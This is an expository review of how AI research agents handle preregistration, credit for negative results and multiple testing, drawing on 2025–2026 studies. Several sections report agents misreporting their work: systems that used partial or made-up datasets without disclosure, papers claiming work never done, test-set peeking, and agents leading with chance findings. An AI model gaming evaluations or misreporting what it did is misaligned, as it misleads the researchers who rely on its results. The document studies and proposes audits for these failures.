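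Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the second, models read pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day the person had eaten less. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets between the days, so the models should have picked the second day about half the time.

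The researchers tried 11 versions of the instructions and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a version as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They checked whether each successful hack also worked on the next model released, and it failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

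The researchers registered the whole procedure on March 25, 2026, and six days later xAI released Grok 4.20, an eligible model. Seven hacks had worked on OpenAI's GPT 5.4, the latest model before the registration, but six of them failed on Grok.

Four of the six review hacks that carried over from one model to the next gave the model ten reviews at a time. Two of these four produced false AI labels on three successive models, one from Google and two from Anthropic.

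The diary results are weaker evidence than they appear. Of the 184 usable combinations of model and version, 44 (24%) crossed the 53% line. Versions that had just worked on one model worked on the next only slightly more often, 27% of the time. With 100 diary pairs, a model that guessed at random would cross the line 31% of the time, so most of the diary hacks were probably noise and would not be expected to carry over. Only two combinations reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for significance in a one-sided test. The choice of version seems to have mattered more in the review task, where 12% of all combinations crossed the line, compared with 26% of those that had just worked on the previous model.

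A new model can also produce false results. Two versions that had given 51% on the diaries with GPT 5.4 gave 58% with Grok 4.20, so an honest researcher who had registered either one could have been misled. The protocol stops researchers from searching for convenient instructions, but it cannot make the next model accurate. The texts also stay the same, so if the diaries contained a chance pattern, every accurate model would find it, and the researcher would need diaries from other people.

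The protocol seems to preserve real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, a test on the next model detected the difference about as reliably as a repeat test on the same model. Waiting for a new model without registering anything would not be enough, since four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one version that worked.

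Thomas and colleagues want AI research agents to follow the protocol whenever they use a language model in an analysis. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model. That is a long time for an agent that can finish an experiment in minutes, so the protocol would best suit the few results that people intend to rely on.

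### A registration form for experiments on AI agents

Other researchers run behavioural experiments in which AI agents take the place of human participants. Michelle Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* proposes a registration form for these experiments. Researchers must list the exact version of each model, the full text of the prompts, the settings, and limits on how much computing the agents may use. They must also state how they will handle refusals and unreadable answers, and disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, which could be logged automatically.

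The form allows plans that depend on early results if the researchers state the rule first. For example, they might register a plan to switch to harder questions if agents answer more than 90% correctly in a pilot. To show that a result holds for several models, they have to name all the models in advance and report every result.

Vaccaro illustrates the need for these rules with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1 on a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness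 check.

The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because researchers can easily try many versions and report one. Vaccaro is right about that risk, but a low price also makes it easier for readers to try other versions. A journal could have an agent run a few hundred of them before accepting a paper, which would be more informative about robustness than preregistering one version.

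### Recording expectations before each test

The form requires a clear label for exploratory work, but not a plan. Some agents go further and record what they expect before every analysis, even when nobody has given them a question.

*StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes an agent that searches a dataset for anything worth claiming. When it notices a pattern, it writes down a main hypothesis, some rival explanations and some checks for errors. Before running each analysis, it records the effect it expects. Afterwards it decides whether the evidence supports, weakens or refutes each hypothesis, or leaves it open. An unexpected result can become a new line of investigation. The agent can stop when the remaining leads look unpromising, although the experiments also capped it at 40 code runs per task.

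In one example, an agent investigated whether reading faster reduces accuracy more for people with dyslexia than for others. It found the effect and ruled out differences between the pages as an explanation. But a resampling check was inconclusive, so the agent made only a cautious claim.

Across 40 tasks, an AI judge rated 64 of 261 claims from the agent tested by Chen and colleagues as both well supported and valuable. The closest rival produced 52 such claims out of 250, and a plain agent produced 47 out of 381. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agent from keeping a lasting record of its hypotheses and evidence, 24 of its 184 claims met the same standard. DISCO clears its selector's memory, but it also keeps a record between rounds, though a less detailed one.

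These scores don't measure false discoveries. The judge considered whether the analysis supported the claim, and an analysis can support a claim about a correlation that arose by chance in the dataset. Chen and colleagues say that the agent's measure of surprise is a rough guide and not a calibrated statistical test. The agent would still need fresh data to find out which of its 64 best claims were true.

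*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) represents a language model's expectations as numbers. The software repeatedly asks the model whether a hypothesis is true, then shows it the results of a test and asks again. Suppose the model answers yes three times out of ten before the test and nine times out of ten afterwards. The method adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the first ten answers, so its initial estimate of the model's belief is 4/12, or 33%. Including the later answers raises the estimate to 13/22, or 59%. The result counts as a surprise because the estimate has crossed 50%.

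The agent then returns more often to lines of investigation that have produced surprises, and stops after testing 500 hypotheses. In experiments on 21 datasets, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than rival methods. About two-thirds of these findings also surprised human experts.

An agent that has recorded its expectations can't pretend to have predicted a result that surprised it. But searching for surprises also selects for errors. Suppose an agent disbelieves 420 hypotheses and is right about 400 of them. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the 400 false hypotheses produce about 20 surprising results, and the 20 true ones produce about 16. More than half of the surprises are false. Agarwal and colleagues tested hypotheses on the same dataset the agent was exploring, so it would be sensible to check the surprises next on data the agent had not used.

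Agarwal and colleagues chose datasets partly for their connection to prominent publications, so the language model may already have known some of the results from its training data. Looking for surprises may reduce this problem, because confirming a result the model already believed would not count as a surprise, and the agent would have less reason to present it as a discovery.

### Results that certify themselves

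Some results need neither a registered plan nor held-out data. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and the search for better computer programs, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the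 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A sound proof checker will reject every faulty proof, even if an agent submits a million of them, so readers of a proof that passes don't need to know how many attempts failed first or whether Claude took an expected route. They do need to know the number of attempts for statistical tests, because an agent that tests a million false hypotheses at the 5% level will get about 50,000 false positives. Results-blind review would make little sense for proofs, because referees would be ignoring the proof itself.

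People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Programs can be harder to judge than proofs, because a program that passes every test may work only on those tests, just as the best of 20 hospital algorithms can score highest by luck.

The result of a biology experiment has to be checked separately from the experiment that produced it. An agent can suggest within seconds that a dish of worms should move to another shelf of the incubator, but somebody still has to raise another batch of worms to test that.

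## What agents explore when credit does not depend on results

The questions an agent works on depend partly on what earns it credit. Proof checkers and held-out data help people find out whether its findings are true, but they don't determine what it studies. An agent that gets the same credit whatever it finds can try unlikely ideas without losing credit if they fail, but it can also earn credit for safe checks that teach people little. Critics of plan-based review expect it to undervalue discovery in human science, and experiments from 2026 give some idea of what happens with agents.

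### A society of 936 agents

The largest experiment is *A Society of AI Scientists*, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a company that runs a website for discussing research papers. They published it on November 19, 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. People supplied the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, most of them experiments on language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

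Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited them just as often. About 212 of the studies (22.6%) reported support for their main hypothesis. That is about half the share that Chambers and Tzavella give for registered reports in psychology. The agents evidently did not hide their failures, although a low success rate can also mean that the hypotheses were poor.

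They were also good at checking results. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Other agents recomputed main findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. One agent withdrew its own paper after discovering that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

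Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of significance as proof that no effect existed. But a null result means very little if the experiment was too small to detect a real effect. If every null result earns full credit, an agent has no reason to run a larger experiment unless referees check the plan's statistical power first, as they do for registered reports.

The agents produced few new ideas. Their largest line of research was continual learning, or teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies in this area with 166 human papers that major conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies, and 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing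 method, compared with 11%. Most of the agents diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves and did not propose a solution.

### Why the credit rule may not be to blame

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents were more rigorous than people but introduced far fewer new concepts. Maier describes no comparison group of agents that received more credit for positive results, so we can't tell whether giving negative results equal credit made the agents introduce new concepts less often, more often or equally often.

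The human papers were also a selected group, because conferences prefer papers that introduce something new. Suppose people submit 1,000 papers, half of which introduce something new, and a conference accepts 45% of those and 5% of the rest. It accepts 250 papers, of which 225 (90%) introduce something new, so the accepted papers make human research look almost twice as inventive as it is.

A second comparison avoids much of this selection because it uses human preprints, which authors can post without a conference's approval. Two of Google's Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 matched preprints without seeing the authors' names. On a ten-point scale, the agent studies scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and only 0.39 points lower for novelty. The small novelty gap suggests that selection explains part of the difference between 20% and 90%, although a rating is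 not the same measure as a count of new methods. AI ratings are also a doubtful measure of novelty. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that automated evaluators agree only weakly with expert scientists.

Other differences could matter as much as the credit rule. The human authors had different budgets and could choose their own topics. The first laboratory used a structured process for replicating results, and its papers account for all of the agents' overall advantage in the ratings. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. Even the agents' rigour may therefore come more from how one laboratory organised them than from the credit rule.

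The rule could still have discouraged invention. Suppose a diagnosis takes one day of computing, a new method takes five, and every sound study earns one point. In five days, an agent can earn five points by diagnosing problems or one by developing a method. Now suppose a method that beats the best existing one earns 50 points, a method that fails earns nothing, and the chance of success is one in five. Developing a method is then worth ten points on average, twice what five days of diagnosis would earn.

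The trouble in this example comes from giving every study the same credit, which results-blind review doesn't require. A referee could give an ambitious plan ten points before anyone ran it, and the agent would keep them even if the method failed. Other schemes reward checking directly. In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) describes MoltJournal, a preprint server where AI agents earn the right to publish only by writing adequate reviews of other papers.

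The society included some controlled trials of a related question. When agents could see one another's scores, they crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Hiding results may therefore help a group of agents search more widely. But these trials did not change how agents earned credit.

### Paying for research before it starts

In Research City, credit comes before the results. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, described this system of agents in October. They count some ten thousand agents that have done research in it, including a few hundred principal investigators, which are long-lived agents that each direct a research group. They do not name the underlying models. Credit in the city is computing time, measured in dollars, and the agents compete for it as follows:

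1. A human governor, called the mayor, issues a call for proposals with a brief, a budget and a time horizon, and chooses which laboratories receive it.
2. Each principal investigator in those laboratories either proposes a project or declines and explains why the work isn't worth doing.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal independently. One considers whether the method would support the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is a bet worth taking.
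4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants, and any unspent credit goes back to the common pool.

The designers give each principal investigator a role. "Mavericks" propose risky work unlike what others are doing, and "followers" extend approaches that already look promising. "Skeptics" propose replications and stress tests, and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Each principal investigator also has a risk tolerance, which sets how far it will stray from its laboratory's usual subject. The designers can change the mix without telling any agent what to study.

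A laboratory loses no credit for a failed prediction, because the judges funded its proposal before anyone knew the result. One laboratory put a numerical prediction in its proposal and later reported that the measurement did not match it. Another found that widening a model late in training made it unusable.

Results can still affect later grants through reputation, which depends on whether a principal investigator's projects succeed. The designers can let judges see these reputations, but they have not decided whether a well-run negative result counts as a success. If it doesn't, an agent that takes risks would keep its current grant but could lose future funding. When judges can see reputations, the design calls for a lottery among proposals near the funding line, which gives agents with weaker records a better chance.

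The agents submitted about 150 proposals, and a few dozen received grants. The judges of method and value gave average scores within a point of each other, but the judge of boldness scored the same proposals about twelve points lower on a 100-point scale. Asaria and colleagues say that either bold proposals are scarce or this judge is too harsh, and that rescoring the proposals with different instructions could show which.

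If the city averages the three judges' scores, a harsh judge who takes twelve points off every proposal lowers every average by four and leaves the ranking unchanged. Bold proposals face a bigger problem if the other two judges dislike risk. A safe proposal with scores of 80 for method, 80 for value and 60 for boldness would average 73. A risky one with 65, 65 and 85 would average 72 and lose.

### A 30% saving that the laboratories dispute

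The mayor first asked the city to improve pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from large amounts of text, but did not suggest a technique. The laboratories read the literature and proposed "growth", building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One of the first laboratories to receive a grant found that growth had a small advantage. Its paper left open whether training the small model should count toward the training budget, and another laboratory found that this choice could change whether growth was better.

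A later call for proposals went to every laboratory. A laboratory that had not taken part in the early work proposed to rebuild the whole training process and count the computing used to train the small model as part of the grown model's total. It reported that the grown model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17% lower than that of a model trained from scratch. This advantage was more than twice as large as the earlier one. The laboratory estimated that growing a model reached the same quality as training from scratch with about 30% less computing.

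Several laboratories independently tested whether growth still beats training from scratch under this accounting, and they disagreed. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question. The laboratory whose result favoured growth ran each method three times, and the gap between the methods was almost a hundred times the differences among its from-scratch runs. Luck in individual runs therefore can't explain the gap, but something peculiar to that laboratory's data or software could. The laboratory had reconstructed the training text, and its from-scratch model performed quite differently from the one in the earlier paper.

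Growth was already in the literature, so the main result is a better test of a known idea. But the question about accounting came from the agents' own work, and a laboratory could win money to pursue it. Funding one project at a time let the question change, much as incremental registration does for human researchers. The city's record so far contains useful checking and some exploration, but the papers have had no external review.

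Research City has no comparison group either, as Asaria and colleagues have not yet tested it against other ways of organising agents with the same amount of computing. They cite an earlier experiment in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced findings that were more novel and better than those of independent agents on the same budget. The experiment makes it less likely that review always suppresses novelty, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving credit before the results.

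### Agents that gave up their best claims

Agents can favour negative results even when nobody promises equal credit for them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar data. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work.

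Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credit for experiments to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS. The agents knew that the graders would use the conference's criteria. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering, and the authors thought their first hypotheses were reasonable. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them quickly. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist, which the original author Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

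Of 11 collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand, seven expected the agents to p-hack or pick favourable results. Instead, the agents began with marketable claims and replaced them with negative ones. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. By contrast, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that current AI scientists lean towards positive findings.

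Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed because they reserve the term for deceiving a grader into accepting an unsupported result. They also note that the agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed one agent towards a negative conclusion.

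The agents in this test had no promise of equal credit, yet like the society, they produced careful negative results and few new ideas. The credit rule may therefore not be needed to explain that pattern. But the evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers.

Stage 1 review might have helped these agents, since many of the graders' objections were to the choice of data and experiments, which a referee can see in a plan. AI reviews of the agents' drafts identified many of the same problems, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. A referee who withheld funding until the agent had a better dataset would have had more influence than one who commented on a finished experiment.

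### What newer models can do

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found a real dataset, registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result. But it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying different hypotheses, and had little left for a proper test. Kirgis and colleagues planned to run more papers with stronger models.

A separate test in October, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), included stronger models, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Scientists proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed what a successful one must contain. Nine agents each attempted 15 follow-ups, about half of them exploratory. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions. An AI judge found that 114 failed on integrity, most often because they claimed work that the agent had not done or because the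 paper, code and records did not match.

GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six, which suggests that models are improving. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have graded its own papers leniently. The scientists chose the directions, so the test is better evidence of how well agents carry out research than of which questions they would choose.

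In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. No model met the institute's standard for its employees, but the tasks did not measure novelty.

Some evidence suggests that agents explore narrowly even before any credit rule applies. In the study that Evans reports, published in June, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Models that reason before answering explored more widely than those that don't, but none spontaneously proposed that an effect would be absent. In October, *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) likewise described fully autonomous agents as having a "limited ideation radius".

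The scientists in Evans's study also preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued probable truth over novelty. Like stage 1 referees, they judged ideas without seeing results, so their preferences support the critics' fear about plan-based review. An AI judge trained to imitate such ratings could pass these preferences on to agents.

But agents can produce new results when a computer can check them. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, August 2026) describes agents that chose their own directions while working on shared mathematical problems. They obtained new results on five problems, including new ways to arrange 604 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one in 11 dimensions. The agents in the society may therefore have been capable of more novelty than they showed, although feedback is less certain in continual learning than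 in geometry.

### How to separate the rule from the ability

Asaria and colleagues plan to compare Research City with a group of unorganised agents and with agents that follow a central planner, giving each group the same amount of computing. The comparison would help people choose between the three systems, but it could not isolate the effect of the credit rule, because the systems differ in many ways besides when credit arrives.

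To find that out, researchers could give many laboratories the same models, topics and computing budget and randomly assign each laboratory to one of four rules:

- credit for the plan, before the work begins
- equal credit for every sound study, whatever it finds
- extra credit for positive results
- extra credit for sound studies that outside experts consider new.

Any difference between the first three groups would come from the credit rule. The fourth group would help measure the agents' ability. If its agents also introduced little that was new, ability would probably be the main limit. If they introduced much more than the others, that would show that agents were capable of novelty but the other rules had failed to encourage it. Repeating the experiment with a stronger model would show whether novelty rises under every rule as models improve.

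Experts who don't know which credit rule applied should judge the studies, including those that agents abandoned, since one rule might lead agents to drop more failures than another. Somebody should also retest the new claims on fresh data, so that a group can't appear more inventive by making more mistakes.

The experiment would have to be large. It would need about 138 independent studies under each of two rules to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% in the share of studies with something new. Studies from the same laboratory resemble one another, so the experiment would need more than that. Laboratories in the society average 27 studies each. At that size, each rule would need about 12 laboratories if the correlation between studies from the same laboratory were 0.05, and about 32 if it were 0.2.

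Even this experiment would test only how existing agents respond to a rule in their instructions. Their habits come partly from training, so a new rule may not change those habits much. To learn what the rule would do as a training reward, researchers would have to train copies of one model under different rules. They would then give all the copies the same instructions and a new subject to explore.

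## How the line between exploring and confirming is gamed

When a journal or a training rule treats exploratory and confirmatory work differently, people and agents have a reason to misstate which one they did. The practices described here are ways to get the greater trust given to confirmatory results while keeping the greater freedom allowed in exploratory work. Some are fraud, but researchers can do most of them without noticing, and an agent can do them just by following its instructions.

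### Registering too late or too loosely

The crudest method is to run the study first and register it afterwards. FORRT's *PARKing*, a glossary entry on open science, calls this "preregistering after results are known" and notes that researchers can repeat the experiment as often as they like before registering. If a treatment does nothing and each experiment has a 5% chance of a false positive, a team will need 20 attempts on average to get one. It can then register a plan for that experiment, wait a few weeks and submit a paper presenting the result as a confirmed prediction.

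Spector, in *PARKing Is Another Questionable Research Practice*, suspects that researchers preregister studies after seeing the results, given how common questionable practices are in general. Such cases would be hard to count, since a successful late registration looks just like an honest one.

An agent can register a plan after seeing the data without intending to deceive, because agents usually start by opening the data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, followed nearly 3,000 agents through an analysis of restaurant employment, and 94% had inspected the data within the first tenth of their steps. A plan written after that inspection isn't blind, whatever its time stamp.

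The obvious remedy is to file the plan before the data exist. Registered reports require this, although a dishonest team could still submit a plan for data it already has. Dated records from a survey company or a laboratory instrument would make that harder. Whoever runs an AI agent can keep the data out of its folder until the agent has filed a plan.

Researchers can also register on time but too vaguely to rule out later choices. *Not all pre-registrations are equal* surveyed 300 preregistrations, ranging from brief notes on hypotheses to full protocols. Some named a statistical test without properly defining the outcome it would apply to. A team that predicts only that a treatment will "improve health", for example, can choose the outcome afterwards. The article also warns that announcing a hypothesis may encourage researchers to design methods that demonstrate it instead of testing it.

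Plans written by AI agents can have gaps too. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write 20 plans for testing a hypothesis about immigration. None had a section stating what results would support the hypothesis.

Templates make plans more complete, and stage 1 referees can demand any missing details. An agent could meet a stricter check by including in its plan a program that takes a dataset and returns "supported" or "not supported". A referee could then run the program on made-up data. If it needs someone to make a choice before it can finish, the plan is too vague.

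### Many plans, missing experiments and reused data

A researcher can register several precise plans in advance and report only the one that worked. If the registry lets people keep plans private, readers will never see the others. There is little direct evidence of this practice. It is much easier for an AI agent than for a laboratory, because an agent could register and run a dozen analyses in an afternoon.

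*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for auditing AI research agents. The claimant fixes the task, model, budget and analysis before the run, and every confirmatory audit that starts uses up part of an error budget, even if nobody finishes it. If the total error budget is 5% and each audit uses 1%, a laboratory gets five attempts, and hiding four of them gains it nothing. An independent authority would keep the records, so that missing attempts would show. But so far Ning and colleagues have run the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, so nobody has tried the scheme on a claimant who wants to cheat.

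Researchers can also leave failed experiments out of the record. According to Replication Index's *P-Hacking Preregistered Studies Can Be Detected*, all nine of Bem's experiments on sensing the future gave significant results. If there was no effect and each experiment had a 5% chance of success, the odds against all nine succeeding were 512 billion to one. The same source reports that the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argued that the best explanation was questionable practices, such as abandoning unpromising studies and later describing them as pilot work.

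Dropping failed experiments would not have been enough on its own, since getting nine false positives at a 5% rate would take about 180 experiments. But if flexible analysis raised the rate to 40%, about 23 experiments would be enough. Flexible analysis thus makes dropping failures more effective, and a log that omits "pilots" hides both practices.

Automated research systems also leave things out of their papers. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave the systems a pattern-recognition task and randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so no honest method could expect to score above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist exceeded that limit in five of its 20 runs, with perfect scores in three. In those five runs it had used only part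 of the data or made up its own dataset, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither. In one of these cases, the reason recorded in its log was faster training, which suggests a shortcut rather than an attempt to deceive.

Luo and colleagues then asked another AI model to sort flawed projects from sound ones. With only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. For selective reporting, it caught 67% of the flawed projects but also flagged 27% of the sound ones. If one paper in ten had this flaw, nearly four in five of its warnings would be false alarms. Editors can therefore use logs to decide where to look, but a flag doesn't prove that a project is flawed. These logs were also fairly complete because software kept them.

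The line can also be gamed by testing one idea after another on held-out data until something passes. The design of the two systems that Luo and colleagues studied makes this easy, because the scoring step that decides which experiment to pursue or report had access to results on the test data.

To find out whether this mattered, Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and reversed only the test results. The experiment with the worst training and validation scores now had the best test score. The AI Scientist chose that experiment in none of 200 trials before the reversal and in 49% of trials after it. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

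A person who saw a good validation score beside a terrible test score might also prefer another experiment. The mistake is to give the scoring step any access to the test results. This inflates results more when the test set is small. Picking the method with the highest test score from five equally good ones, each about 75% accurate, adds roughly half a percentage point with 10,000 independent test examples and 5 points with 100. Developers can fix the problem by using validation data to choose a method and then scoring it once on the test set. Ning and colleagues' protocol requires the agent to commit to its final output before the sealed scores are revealed.

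### Trivial tests and the exploratory label

Suppose a team registers the hypothesis that people who stay awake all night feel sleepier the next day. The data support it, as expected. The team also looks at 30 other measures and notices that the sleep-deprived people gave less to charity. The abstract describes a preregistered study of sleep loss and leads with the charity finding. Every sentence is true, but readers will trust that finding as if the team had preregistered it.

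Researchers can game the line between exploring and confirming without a trivial hypothesis. The retracted paper by Protzko's team wrongly presented the analysis behind its headline claim as preregistered.

Stage 1 referees can reject a trivial hypothesis, which is one advantage of registered reports over ordinary preregistration. Journals could also award badges to individual claims rather than whole papers. An editor can quickly test a paper by crossing out everything in the abstract that the plan did not cover and seeing whether the paper is still interesting.

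Researchers can also call a failed or badly designed test exploratory. They present a small experiment that did not find the predicted effect as a pilot study with a promising lead, and referees stop asking about its sample size. The current *Cortex* guidelines no longer explicitly forbid this.

The label "exploratory" should limit what the authors claim, without lowering the standards for measurement or disclosure. Editors can ask whether the team registered a test that failed, how widely it searched, and whether the data were good enough for the search. An agent can easily add the label to any report, so a reader learns very little about the quality of the work from the label alone.

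### Agents asked for one compelling finding

Gunsilius and colleagues measured how often agents present chance patterns as findings. They simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants at four sites. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured after six and twelve months, and the programme affected none of them.

The instructions asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. They encouraged agents to compare outcomes and groups of participants, to explain their choice and to discuss its exploratory nature. A codebook fixed the basic statistical method, but the agents chose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants and the control variables.

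Each agent analysed 100 such datasets. Depending on the agent, between 54% and 98% of the usable reports led with a significant result. The last four columns of the table cover only those reports.

| Agent | Led with a significant result | Tests the agent counted (median) | Applied a correction | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
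| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% | 35% |

Significant results were easy to find. Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 tests, and if those were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in 60% of datasets, even without subgroups. An agent that runs 378 tests should expect about 19 false positives. Opus's tests must almost always have produced some significant results, so in nearly half its reports it passed over those and led with something else.

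In the agents' defence, the team had asked for a lead, and a chance pattern can be a reasonable one. The harm comes when somebody reads the p-value as if it came from a planned test. Many reports made that mistake easy by putting the impressive number at the top and the correction further down, much like the abstract about sleep and charity.

### Why the agents' own corrections fail

The three stronger agents corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing, but a standard correction assumes that the researcher fixed the list of tests before seeing the data. The agents counted the tests they ran, and the data had influenced which tests they chose.

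Suppose an agent tests employment first and stops if the result is significant. Otherwise it tests ten more outcomes and corrects for all 11. If it stops after employment, it makes no correction, although it was ready to run ten more tests. Each calculation is correct for the tests the agent ran, but which tests it runs depends on the data. If all the effects are zero and the tests are independent, the agent reports a false positive about 9% of the time, not 5%.

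Gunsilius and colleagues found this in data from David Card and Alan Krueger's famous minimum wage study. The study compared employment at 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which did not. Given these data, GPT-6.1-Sol reported a p-value of 0.027, then counted 26 tests and corrected it to 0.70.

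When Sol repeated the task on random subsamples of the restaurants, its count of possible analyses ranged from 6 to 194. In at least a quarter of those runs, it chose an analysis outside the original 26. Sol settled on 129 different analyses across the runs, and a Bonferroni correction for just 38 would raise the p-value of 0.027 to 1. The original list was therefore too short to justify the correction, although correcting for those 26 analyses would still make the finding non-significant.

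Even correcting for a fixed list of analyses would only limit the chance of a false finding anywhere on the list, and it would treat every analysis alike. An agent might report one analysis whatever the result and another only when the result looks good, and the second needs a much larger correction than the first.

The agents' corrections also discarded real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 simulated datasets that had a real effect on employment and for which Sol had reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. It kept 30 of the 49 effects, while a correction based on how often Sol reports that analysis when there is no effect kept 39.

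### Replaying the agent

That second correction required many runs on data known to contain no effect, which researchers don't normally have. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore propose a method that uses only the original dataset. It works because researchers can reset an agent and run it again:

1. The agent analyses the full data, reports a p-value and saves the code for its chosen analysis.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples, each perhaps a tenth of the size of the original.
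3. They run the saved code on each subsample. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is at least as small as the original one.
4. They reset the agent and give it the original instructions with a subsample in place of the full data.
5. They record how often it chooses the same analysis on favourable subsamples and how often on the others.

Let p be the original p-value, a₁ the rate at which the agent chooses the same analysis on favourable subsamples, and a₀ the rate on the rest. Then

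corrected p = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If the null hypothesis is true, a share p of all datasets would give a result at least as good as the original. The formula gives that share among only the datasets on which the agent would have chosen this analysis. If the agent chooses it equally often whether or not the result is that good, the p-value stays the same. If the agent never chooses it on subsamples that give a worse result, the corrected value is 1.

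In the restaurant study, GPT-6-Luna reported that the wage increase had raised employment by about three full-time workers per restaurant, with p = 0.025. It chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, so

corrected p = 0.025 × 0.126 / (0.025 × 0.126 + 0.975 × 0.072) ≈ 0.043.

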